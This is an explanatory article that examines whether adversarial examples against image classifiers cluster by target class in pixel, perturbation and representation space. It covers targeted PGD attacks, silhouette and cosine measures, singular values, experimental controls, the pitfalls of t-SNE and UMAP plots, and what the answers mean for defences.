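# Do adversarial examples cluster by target class, and what would that mean for defences?

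## What are adversarial examples, and what could it mean for them to cluster?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers have studied adversarial examples mostly in images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered photographs that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, had labelled correctly. One figure shows altered photographs of several different subjects. Each is hard to tell from its original, but AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich".

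Those photographs share a label, and they might also be alike in other ways. They might lie near one another in the space of possible images, the changes made to them might be similar, or the network might respond to all of them in the same way internally. Any one of these could be true without the others.

### Classifiers and decision regions

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. An image of 32×32 pixels with three colour channels has 3,072 of them, each a whole number from 0 to 255 that programmers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. The image is therefore a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called pixel space. An image classifier f turns that point into a list of scores, one for each class, and its label for x is the class with the highest score.

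The decision region of "ship" is the set of all inputs that a classifier labels "ship". *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) treats a classifier as a partition of pixel space into such regions, with a decision boundary wherever the top two scores are equal. The attacker starts from an unaltered image x, the original, which normally lies in the region of its true class, called the source class. Adding a perturbation δ gives the adversarial example x + δ, which lies across a boundary. If the attacker wanted a specific wrong class, that class is the target class.

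*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three definitions of success. Depending on the definition, the classifier's label for the altered image must differ from its label for the original, from the true class of the original, or from the true class of the altered image. The three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is small. A targeted attack must meet a stricter condition, which is that the classifier labels x + δ as the target class.

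### The budget

Someone allowed to change an image without limit could turn a picture of a cat into a real picture of a dog, and the label "dog" would then be correct. Attacks are therefore given a budget, written ε, which is the largest perturbation size allowed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three common norms (rules that give a vector a length) for measuring that size. L0 counts how many pixel values change, L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. None of them matches human perception perfectly.

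An L∞ budget of 8/255 on a 32×32 colour image lets all 3,072 pixel values change at once by up to 8 each, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The largest such perturbation has an L2 length of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. Changing a single pixel value from 0 to 255 has an L2 length of only 1, yet the L∞ budget rules it out. Whether two images count as close therefore depends on the distance used, and so does whether adversarial examples cluster.

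*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes are enough because their effects add up across many pixel values. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction that its weight favours raises the score by εmn. For the budget above, that is about 96m, compared with 0.03m from changing a single typical value. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

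### A targeted attack, step by step

There are too many possible perturbations to try one by one. Even if pixel values change only in whole levels, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 choices for each value, or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ perturbations in total. Random noise also works poorly. Szegedy and colleagues added enough noise to handwritten digits to make them hardly readable, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial perturbations with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

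An attacker who has access to the network's weights can instead use the gradient, the rate at which a chosen quantity changes as each pixel value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε along the signs of the gradient. A single step takes little computation, but testing with it makes networks look safer than they are, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes in its survey of attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argues that PGD is the strongest attack that uses gradients alone, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark for defences.

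The targeted version, which Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, set out beside the untargeted one, repeats this update:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₖ, c) ) )

Here c is the target class, α is the step size, and L(xₖ, c) is the loss, a number that is small when the classifier gives c a high probability. Π projects the result back into the budget. The example below uses ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255.

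1. The attacker sets x₀ to the original, or to a random point within the budget around it.
2. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image: 3,072 numbers, one per pixel value.
3. Only the signs count. Where raising a pixel value would raise the loss, the attacker lowers that value by 2 levels; where raising it would reduce the loss, the attacker raises it by 2.
4. Projection undoes any overshoot. A pixel value that began at 100 and has risen four times stands at 108. A fifth rise would take it to 110, so it goes back to 108. Values below 0 or above 255 go back to the limit too.
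5. The attacker returns to the second step and continues for a fixed number of rounds, or until the label is c.

The loop is the same for an L2 budget, but the step and projection differ. The number of rounds matters, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) puts the upper limit for a strong attack in the thousands.

An untargeted attack differs in two symbols. It uses the true class y in place of c, and a plus sign in place of the minus, so that each step makes the correct answer less likely:

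xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₖ, y) ) )

In an untargeted attack, the image ends up in whatever wrong class it reaches. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes this as a quicker and often less accurate substitute for targeting every class in turn and keeping the closest result. Untargeted attacks give each example a final label but no target class, and those labels can be spread very unevenly across classes. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave pure noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, almost half of its confident answers were "frog" and none were "airplane". Noise is not an adversarial example, but this result is a reason to prefer targeted attacks as evidence on clustering by target class, because the experimenter decides how many examples go to each class.

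An adversarial example aimed at a particular class needs more distortion than one that only has to cause a misclassification. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the difference on three image collections, at sizes from 64×64 to 400×400, and found that it was modest, and smaller for larger images.

### Points, perturbations and representations

Suppose an attacker pushes many original images towards one target class. This produces three sets of vectors: the altered images x + δ, the perturbations δ, and the representations h(x + δ), where h(x) is the vector of activations that an input x produces at a chosen layer of the network. Each set may or may not form a cluster, meaning a group whose members are closer to each other than to non-members under a stated distance.

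A toy classifier shows how the answers can differ. Each image has two pixels, with values from 0 to 1. The classifier uses only the second pixel, labelling the image "low" if that pixel is below 0.4, "middle" from 0.4 to 0.6 and "high" above 0.6. The representation h is the second pixel's value.

| Original x | Source class | Target class | Perturbation δ | Point x + δ | h(x + δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
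| (0.1, 0.50) | middle | high | (0, +0.15) | (0.1, 0.65) | 0.65 |
| (0.9, 0.50) | middle | high | (0, +0.15) | (0.9, 0.65) | 0.65 |
| (0.1, 0.50) | middle | low | (0, −0.15) | (0.1, 0.35) | 0.35 |
| (0.9, 0.50) | middle | low | (0, −0.15) | (0.9, 0.35) | 0.35 |
| (0.1, 0.67) | high | middle | (0, −0.15) | (0.1, 0.52) | 0.52 |
| (0.9, 0.33) | low | middle | (0, +0.15) | (0.9, 0.48) | 0.48 |

The points stay near where they started instead of clustering by target class. The two images that the attack pushed to "high" are 0.8 apart, while the first is only 0.3 from the version of the same original that the attack pushed to "low".

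In the first four rows, every original starts in the middle, and the perturbations group perfectly by target class, with one vector for "high" and another for "low". In the last two rows, both attacks target "middle", but one starts from above and the other from below, so their perturbations point in opposite directions. The downward perturbation is identical to those that target "low". The perturbations therefore group by direction, which depends on the source class as well as the target.

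Only the representations group by target class in all six rows, partly because of the choice of h. If h were an early layer that kept both pixel values, the representations would be as scattered as the points.

A shared label also does not guarantee a tight group at the last layer of a real network. In the design Joe and colleagues describe, the network multiplies the last layer's activations by a matrix of weights to get the scores. The label depends only on which score is highest, so two representations can be far apart and still get the same label.

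### Closeness and connection

People also describe adversarial examples as forming "regions", which is a different idea from clustering. A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by an unbroken path that stays inside it. In the toy classifier, the region "high" is a connected strip, so such a path joins (0.1, 0.65) to (0.9, 0.65) even though the two points are far apart. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial region as the connected set of inputs around an adversarial example that all mislead the classifier in a similar way.

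Early accounts disagreed about what such regions look like. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit. Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from an original input in the direction of an attack and found that once the model gave a wrong label, it kept giving that label over a wide stretch of the line, which fits badly with isolated pockets.

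Fawzi and colleagues then looked for paths that cross a decision region without leaving it. Their method draws a straight line between two images with the same label. If the midpoint falls outside the region, the method moves it back in with a small change and repeats the process on each half. They ran this on CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In one set of 1,000 pairs, one image was ordinary and the other was a picture of something else that a targeted perturbation had pushed into the same class. They found a path every time. But the regions were not convex. A weighted average of two images from a region stayed inside about 80% of the time, and averages of five or more usually fell outside. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found paths within the "ship" region between every pair of correctly classified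 ships in its test set.

In more recent work that goes beyond paths, *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026), the researchers drew closed loops through four images with the same label and tried to fill each loop with a surface that stays within that label's region. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops across six ImageNet classifiers, but they could check labels only at sampled points, so they would miss a small enough hole. The four images in each loop were ordinary ones, so the result applies to the regions that attacks push images into, not to adversarial examples themselves. Still, it makes it hard to argue that a classifier with boundaries close to its images must have fragmented regions.

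None of this means that the adversarial examples are close together. Mądry and colleagues ran untargeted PGD from many random starting points around the same original. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, at angles close to 90°. But along the straight line between two end points, the loss stayed well above that of a random point. Although high loss doesn't prove that the label is wrong, even attacks on a single image seem to produce adversarial examples that are connected without being clustered.

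### What a defender or an attacker could do with a cluster

If adversarial examples for each target class formed a recognisable group, a defender might use a detector to block inputs in that group before the system acts on them. The group would have to be separate from ordinary images of that class, or the detector would block those too. Shared structure could also help an attacker. If the same change fools the system on many images, the attacker could prepare one universal perturbation and reuse it on most inputs.

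The damage could also spread beyond one network through transfer, which happens when an adversarial example made for one model also works on another. A defence that relies on a cluster has to survive an adaptive attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, because that attacker can look for examples outside the cluster. The other main use of shared structure would be in adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on correctly labelled adversarial examples.

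## How can clustering be measured without being misled?

The same set of perturbations can score close to zero on one common measure of clustering and close to perfect on another. Most of the measures work for altered images, perturbations and representations, but each misses different things.

### Neighbours and silhouettes

The simplest measure is the share of each vector's k nearest neighbours that have the same target class. With ten equally common targets, this share is about 10% if the vectors are unrelated to their targets. The measure works for groups of any shape, including when one class forms several separate clumps. *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (Steinberg and Munro, 2021) gives this as a reason for comparing adversarial representations with their nearest neighbours and not with the centre of each class. But the share does not depend on how far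 apart the groups are, so two groups that almost touch can score as well as two that are far apart.

A careless design can push the share of nearest neighbours with the same target below chance. Suppose an attacker pushes each photograph towards nine different targets. In pixel space, the nine versions differ from one another by at most twice the perturbation budget, which is usually far less than the distance to any other photograph. The nearest neighbour of each version is then another version of the same photograph with a different target, and the share falls to zero. Ignoring neighbours made from the same photograph avoids this.

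The silhouette score does take distance into account. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, define it for a vector i as

S(i) = ( b(i) − a(i) ) / max( a(i), b(i) )

where a(i) is the average distance from i to the other members of its group, and b(i) is the average distance from i to the members of the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1. A score near 0 means that the groups are barely separate, and a negative score means that they overlap.

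For the six attacks on the two-pixel toy classifier, the average silhouette by target class is −0.40 for the altered images, 0.33 for the perturbations and 0.90 for the representations. The 0.33 is misleading because it averages four scores of 1, for the targets "high" and "low", with two scores of −1, for "middle", whose two perturbations point in opposite directions. Reporting the score for each class as well as the average is therefore safer. The silhouette also favours compact, round groups, so a long, thin group can score badly even when nothing else lies near it.

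### Cosines and averages

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In high dimensions, almost any two random vectors are close to perpendicular. *ABID* (2020) derives the exact distribution of their cosines, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√m in m dimensions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.036 for 768 dimensions and notes that more than 99.7% of random pairs have cosines within three standard deviations of zero. For a small colour image with 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.018, so nearly all random pairs have cosines between −0.054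 and 0.054.

This baseline holds only for vectors with no preferred direction, which rules out unprocessed images. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) derives the limit of the cosine, as the dimension grows, for vectors whose coordinates are independent and uniform over some range. If the range is symmetric around zero, the cosine tends to 0. If it runs from 0 to 1, as pixel values do, the formula gives 0.75, so two images of unrelated noise would have a high cosine similarity. Cosines suit perturbations better than images because a perturbation's coordinates can be positive or negative.

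Now suppose that two perturbations towards "dog" have a cosine of 0.05. That is an angle of 87°, and a random pair could easily reach it. It would be natural to conclude that the perturbations have nothing in common, but that could be badly wrong. Scale every perturbation to length 1 and suppose that each has the form

δᵢ = √0.05 · s + √0.95 · uᵢ

Here s is a unit vector that all the perturbations share, and uᵢ is a unit vector specific to original i, perpendicular to s and to every other u. The shared part makes up 0.05 of each perturbation's squared length, so any two perturbations have a cosine of exactly 0.05.

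Averaging n of them leaves the shared part intact, while the individual parts mostly cancel because they point in different directions. The squared length of the average is

0.05 + 0.95/n

For 100 perturbations that is 0.05 + 0.0095 = 0.0595, of which the shared part makes up 84%.

| Perturbations averaged | Squared length of the average | Share due to s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.145 | 34% |
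| 100 | 0.0595 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.05095 | 98% |

Each perturbation is at 77° to s, but the average of 100 is at only 24°. When scaled back up to length 1, the average extends about four times as far along s as any one of the perturbations. An experiment on the classifier is needed to tell whether moving along s changes its label.

The mean cosine over many pairs is much more informative than the cosine of one pair. A hundred perturbations form 4,950 pairs. If the vectors were random, the mean of those cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.00026, so a mean of 0.05 would lie almost 200 standard deviations above zero.

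A cosine similarity that looks small can be far above chance when the vectors have many dimensions. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) made five universal perturbations for one network by processing the same images in different orders. No pair had a cosine above 0.1, and they took this as evidence that the perturbations were diverse. But images for such networks have about 150,000 pixel values, and at that size the standard deviation of the cosine between random pairs is about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.1 would be nearly 40 times that, so the perturbations could be diverse and still have much more in common than random vectors do.

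### Singular values

Averages can miss a line that perturbations share when they point in opposite directions along it. The toy classifier's two perturbations towards "middle" average to zero for this reason. Singular values detect the shared line because they depend on squared lengths, so opposite signs don't cancel.

To compute the singular vectors of a set of perturbations, a researcher scales the perturbations to length 1 and uses them as the columns of a matrix. The first singular vector is the direction that accounts for as much as possible of their total squared length. Each later one is perpendicular to all the earlier ones and accounts for as much as possible of the remainder. The square of each singular value is the amount of squared length that its direction accounts for.

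In the worked example with 100 perturbations, the largest squared singular value is 0.95 + 100 × 0.05 = 5.95, and the other 99 are 0.95 each. Taking square roots gives one singular value of 2.44 and 99 of 0.97. A hundred random vectors in 3,072 dimensions would have singular values between roughly 0.82 and 1.18, so the shared direction stands out clearly even though it accounts for only 6% of the total squared length.

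Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this method on CaffeNet. They computed the smallest perturbation that changed the label of each image in a set, and found that the singular values of these perturbations fell off much faster than those of random vectors. To test whether the leading directions affected the network's labels, they drew a random vector from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors. It changed the label of nearly 38% of images not used in the calculation, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length drawn from all of pixel space.

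Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, proved part of the reason for two-class classifiers. They take the gradient direction at each input and compute the covariance matrix of those directions. If its k largest eigenvalues add up to s_k, then the fraction of inputs whose gradient direction has at least a length α inside the corresponding k-dimensional subspace is at least

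1 − (1 − s_k) / (1 − α²)

With s_k = 0.8 and α = 0.5, this comes to 73% of inputs. A random subspace with 100 of 3,072 dimensions does much worse, typically capturing a length of only √(100/3072), or about 0.18.

None of this shows that perturbations group by target class, though. The CaffeNet experiment used untargeted perturbations and pooled them all for analysis. A fast decay could come from a separate direction for each target, or from a few directions shared by all perturbations regardless of target. Telling these apart requires building a separate matrix for each target class and comparing the leading directions.

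### Reading the target class from δ

A more direct test is to train a second classifier on perturbations alone, with the target class as the label, and evaluate it on perturbations of originals it has not seen. Accuracy above chance means that the perturbations carry information about the target, even if they do not form tight groups.

The originals must be new because a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 3,073 points unless the points lie in some special arrangement. High accuracy on its training data can therefore come from memorisation alone.

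Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) came close to running this test in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. They studied perturbations that people add to training images to stop anyone from training a useful model on them. Some came from a method in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), which uses ordinary adversarial examples for this purpose. A linear classifier trained on the perturbations alone fitted 91.5% of the labels for untargeted attacks and 100% for targeted ones. The same kind of classifier fitted only 49.9% of the labels on the unaltered images, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the high fit on the perturbations.

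But these are training accuracies, with no held-out originals. Yu and colleagues also labelled each perturbation with the class of the image it altered, not the attacker's target class. If an attack turns every cat into a dog and every ship into a truck, such a result can't show whether δ encodes the source class or the target. The choice of label can reverse a conclusion. Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial examples were useless for training a classifier of natural images when they kept their original labels, but useful when given their adversarial labels.

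### How high dimension flattens distances

The worked example extends to ten target classes, each with 100 perturbations and its own shared direction. The ten shared directions are perpendicular to one another, and the individual parts of the perturbations are random. The results below are calculated for this idealised data.

| Measure | Result | If target class made no difference |
|---|---|---|
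| Average cosine between perturbations with the same target | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average silhouette | about 0.02 | about 0 |
| Nearest neighbour has the same target | over 99% | 10% |
| Largest singular value within one target class | about 2.4 | about 1.2 |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier on unseen originals | over 99% | 10% |

The silhouette score can show no clusters even when a classifier trained on the same perturbations predicts their target class almost perfectly. Both measurements are correct. Perturbations with the same target are about 1.38 apart, and those with different targets are about 1.41 apart. This difference is consistent enough for a classifier to use, but the silhouette stays near zero because it divides the difference by the much larger distances themselves.

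Distances in high-dimensional data tend to be similar, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) argues that rankings become unreliable when scores bunch together. The paper is about search systems that rank documents by cosine, but the argument applies equally to nearest neighbours. If the shared part in the example were 0.01 instead of 0.05, only about a third of nearest neighbours would have the same target, but the shared direction would still make up half of the average of 100 perturbations.

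### Controls

Comparing perturbations with random noise can make them seem to cluster by target class when they don't. Suppose that every perturbation made for a network contains the same part s, whatever its target. The average of 100 perturbations towards "dog" is then 84% shared direction, and so is the average of 100 towards "ship", with the same direction in both. Both averages differ clearly from noise, even though the perturbations don't cluster by target class. A more informative comparison is with perturbations towards other targets, made by the same attack on the same network. The evidence for clustering is how much higher the cosines are for same-target pairs than for different-target pairs.

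A good experiment would include several other controls:

1. Vary the source class and the target class separately. With CIFAR-10, this means pushing each original towards all nine wrong classes, then comparing pairs that share only a target with pairs that share only a source. Untargeted attacks do not allow this. Steinberg and Munro found that many of their altered automobiles landed among the trucks, so a "truck" group in such data may simply be a group of automobiles.
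2. Keep track of the original. Two perturbations of the same photograph may be alike because of the photograph, and 100 photographs with nine targets each do not amount to 900 independent examples.
3. Change the attack method while keeping the model, and change the model while keeping the attack method. Attacks that use only the signs of the gradient tend to change every pixel value by a similar amount, which makes their perturbations alike in a way that has nothing to do with the target.
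4. Hold out whole originals. All nine versions of a photograph should go into the training set or all nine into the test set. Otherwise the second classifier may learn to recognise photographs.
5. Shuffle the target labels and compute the score again, say 999 times. If the labels made no difference, the true score would beat all 999 shuffled scores only about once in 1,000 experiments. Shuffling within each source class keeps any grouping by source in the baseline.

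### Why plots are weak evidence

Papers often show clusters in a scatter plot made with t-SNE or UMAP, which reduce high-dimensional data to two dimensions. t-SNE converts the distances around each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours, using a scale that adapts to each point. It then arranges the points on a plane so that their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP works similarly but pulls neighbours together more strongly, which produces tighter clumps.

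Neither method tries to preserve the actual distances. Bergam and colleagues show that adding the same constant to every squared distance in a data set leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged. For example, two groups with a squared distance of 1 between members of the same group and 4 between members of different groups have a silhouette of 0.5. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,004, which lowers the silhouette to 0.0015 without changing the plot.

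"t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably" proves that even a perfectly clustered t-SNE plot can come from data with an arbitrarily small silhouette score. In one experiment, changing the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most 1% produced strikingly different plots. Unlike t-SNE, UMAP is not exactly invariant to adding a constant to every squared distance, but it was similarly unstable on this kind of data in the paper's experiments. Adversarial perturbations that are all nearly perpendicular to one another are close to the equidistant case.

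A clustered plot of such data can still be accurate, because adding a constant to the distances keeps their order. The ten groups in the idealised example are real, and a plot might separate them cleanly. But the plot would look the same whether the separation was enormous or barely measurable, and a defender who wants to block one group needs to know how large it is.

The choice of projection also affects the result. Steinberg and Munro attacked 9,276 CIFAR-10 test images and plotted the network's 512-number representations of the altered and ordinary images together. They then checked how often the ordinary image nearest to an altered one on the plot belonged to the class the network now assigned to the altered image. For a ten-step attack similar to PGD, using the same images, network and layer each time, the share was 99.5% with UMAP and 41% with principal component analysis, which keeps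 the two directions of greatest variance. It was 14% when they fitted UMAP to the ordinary images alone and added the altered ones afterwards.

Biologists have argued about such plots for years, because they use them to sort cells into types. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, consider the plots counterproductive even for exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, disagree. They found that t-SNE and UMAP plots were far from arbitrary, since more than 90% of neighbours were of the same cell type in three sets of cell data. But they still advise against using the plots for quantitative analysis, as do de Bodt and colleagues, who recommend testing any pattern independently. Lause and colleagues' own results give good reason to do so, because the silhouette score was much higher in the plots than in the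 original data.

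## Do the altered images gather by target class in pixel space?

At the budgets researchers normally use, an attack moves an image only a small part of the way towards any other image. The altered images therefore stay close to their originals and can't form tight groups by target class. Proving this takes one line of geometry and a measurement of how far apart real images are.

### How far apart two adversarial examples must stay

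Take two originals, x and x′, at a distance D from each other, and let an attacker change each by at most ε. One route from x to x′ runs through the two adversarial examples: from x to x + δ, across to x′ + δ′, and on to x′. A detour can't be shorter than the direct route, so

D ≤ ε + ‖(x + δ) − (x′ + δ′)‖ + ε

and the two adversarial examples are at least D − 2ε apart. This holds for any attack, network and target class, and for any norm as long as D and ε use the same one.

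Each adversarial example is also within ε of its own original. If D is more than 3ε, the two adversarial examples are at least D − 2ε apart, which is more than ε, so each is nearer to its own original than to the other adversarial example.

Suppose an attack moves each photograph by a distance of at most ε, and the original photographs are all more than 4ε apart. The "dog" and "ship" versions of one photograph are then at most 2ε apart, while the "dog" versions of two different photographs are more than 2ε apart. Each altered image's nearest neighbours are therefore other versions of the same photograph, so the images do not cluster by target class in pixel space.

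### How far apart real images are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes). They then gave the images random labels and measured again. The table shows the smallest distance within each training set, with ratios to the budget calculated from their figures.

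| Collection | Budget ε | Smallest distance, true labels | Ratio to ε | Smallest distance, random labels | Ratio to ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 | 0.231 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 | 0.125 | 4.0 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 | 0.012 | 0.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 | 0.000 | 0 |

With true labels, three of the four collections are well above the 4ε threshold. Yang and colleagues summarise the ratios as 3 to 7, which leaves out the 36 for Restricted ImageNet. SVHN is borderline, since its separation of 0.094 is 24 levels out of 255, exactly three times a budget of 8 levels. They got that figure only after removing three of the 73,257 training images, including one that appeared twice with different labels.

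The budget also matters. Mądry and colleagues attacked MNIST with a budget of 0.3, which could leave the closest two images of different digits only 0.137 apart, less than half the distance each can move.

An attacker can push two cats towards "dog", so distances between images of the same class matter too. Random labels are a way to check them. About nine pairs in ten then have different labels regardless of what they show, so the smallest distance between differently labelled images is close to the smallest distance between any two images. This is much smaller than with true labels, and on Restricted ImageNet it is zero because the dataset contains duplicates. But the average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label hardly changes. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with true ones, or about 15 times the budget. For SVHN it is 0.259 and 0.264, more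 than eight times the budget. The exceptions are a small number of near-duplicates, which were already close together before any attack.

Conflicting duplicates also seem to be rare elsewhere. *OCCAM* (2024) reports only four duplicates with different labels among 40,000 training images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

L∞ distance can exaggerate how different two images are, because one very different pixel value is enough to make it large, so L2 distance is a useful check. Suppose the pixel values of two 32×32 colour images differ by a root mean square (the square root of the average squared difference) of 0.2. Their L2 distance is 0.2 × √3072, or about 11.1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attack move each image by an L2 distance of at most 1.74, so the altered images remain at least 7.6 apart.

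These separations also matter for defences, because Yang and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and immune to every perturbation smaller than r. The classifier assigns each input to the class whose set of all possible images is nearest. An adversarial example changed this little is still nearest to its source class, so the classifier labels it correctly. However, nobody has the set of all possible images for each class, so the proof doesn't give a practical way to build the classifier.

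### What a shared perturbation does to the distances

Suppose that an attacker adds exactly the same perturbation to every image. The perturbation cancels out of every comparison:

(x + δ) − (x′ + δ) = x − x′

All the distances between images stay the same, except when clipping changes them by setting pixel values below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit. Much of each MNIST image is pure black, for example, so a perturbation that darkens the background has no effect on those pixels.

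Perfectly clustered perturbations can therefore leave the images as scattered as before. To see how little they help, suppose that every image pushed towards "dog" gets one perturbation and every image pushed towards "ship" gets another. Both have an L2 length of 1.74, and they are perpendicular. Two "dog" examples are still typically 11.1 apart, while a "dog" and a "ship" example are typically

√(11.1² + 2 × 1.74²) ≈ 11.4

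apart, if the originals' positions have nothing to do with their targets. The silhouette score is about 0.02, so a clustering algorithm that relies on distances would find almost nothing.

A learned projection could still separate the two groups completely. The groups are 2.46 (1.74 × √2) apart along the line from one perturbation to the other. If the originals vary equally in every direction, their standard deviation along that line is 0.14 (0.2/√2), so the gap is about 17 standard deviations.

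Real images differ far more in broad patterns of light and dark than in fine texture. A shared perturbation made of fine texture would therefore stand out when the images are projected onto the right direction in pixel space, while one made of broad shading could be hidden by the ordinary differences between photographs.

### Large budgets and patches

The limit D − 2ε falls to zero once the budget ε reaches half the distance D between the originals, so both attacks can then end at the same image. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

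A large perturbation can also turn an image into a real member of the target class. In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) describe an attack on 1,000 SVHN images that pushed each digit towards the next one, and 9 towards 0. As the perturbations grew, the network's accuracy fell to zero and stayed there. Mutual information, which measures how much the network's answers reveal about the true digits, fell at first but then rose to its maximum. The researchers concluded that the altered images had become legitimate examples of their target digits.

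The mutual information alone can't support that conclusion. If the network classifies every altered 4 as a 5, its output reveals the true digit perfectly, whether or not the picture looks like a 5. Galloway and colleagues provide better evidence with pictures made from noise, which they altered until the network assigned full confidence to a chosen digit. The digits were clearly visible with a network trained using weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay, only some of the digits were even faintly visible. So large perturbations can make images resemble the target class, but this depends on the network.

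A patch attack replaces part of an image with a small picture designed to produce the target label. The limit doesn't apply to these attacks either, so they can change the covered pixels by any amount. If everyone uses the same patch in the same place, the covered pixels become identical. A shared patch covering 10% of each image removes about 10% of the squared distance between them, which reduces a distance of 11.1 to 10.5.

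Patches for different targets also move the groups of images further apart. If the pixel values of two patches differ by 0.4 (again as a root mean square), images with different patches are typically about 12.7 apart. This gives a silhouette of about 0.17, several times the 0.02 from the shared perturbation, although the groups still overlap heavily. The clusters would be perfect if a researcher measured distances only within the patched area.

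### How many directions lead out of a class?

Adversarial examples that are far apart may still belong to one connected region. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how many perpendicular directions lead from one original image to a wrong label.

They started from the gradient of the loss. Perpendicular directions have to share it between them, because the squares of their cosines with the gradient can't add up to more than 1. If each direction needs a cosine of at least α, there can be at most 1/α² of them. Now suppose that the loss rises in a straight line and that the shortest successful step has a length m. A step of length ε succeeds if its cosine with the gradient is at least m/ε, so the number of perpendicular directions is about

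(ε/m)²

A budget five times the minimum gives 25 directions, and doubling that budget gives 100.

For a fully connected network trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. When they combined the directions at random into new perturbations of the same length, 99% of these fooled the first network. For a convolutional network the average was only 15 directions, and about two of those fooled a second convolutional network.

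These counts depend on allowing large perturbations. The perturbations had an L2 length of up to 5, which is about 0.18 per pixel on a 28×28 image. For a logistic regression model on the same digits, moving an image a distance of about 4 towards the nearest test image of another class was enough to change its label. The attacks were also untargeted, so the results don't show how many directions lead to any particular class.

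Adversarial examples can lie in many perpendicular directions from an original and still form one connected region. If the boundary near the original is flat, all the adversarial examples within the budget lie in a single cap, the part of a ball that a plane cuts off. The cap is connected, even though two perpendicular perturbations of length ε end √2ε apart.

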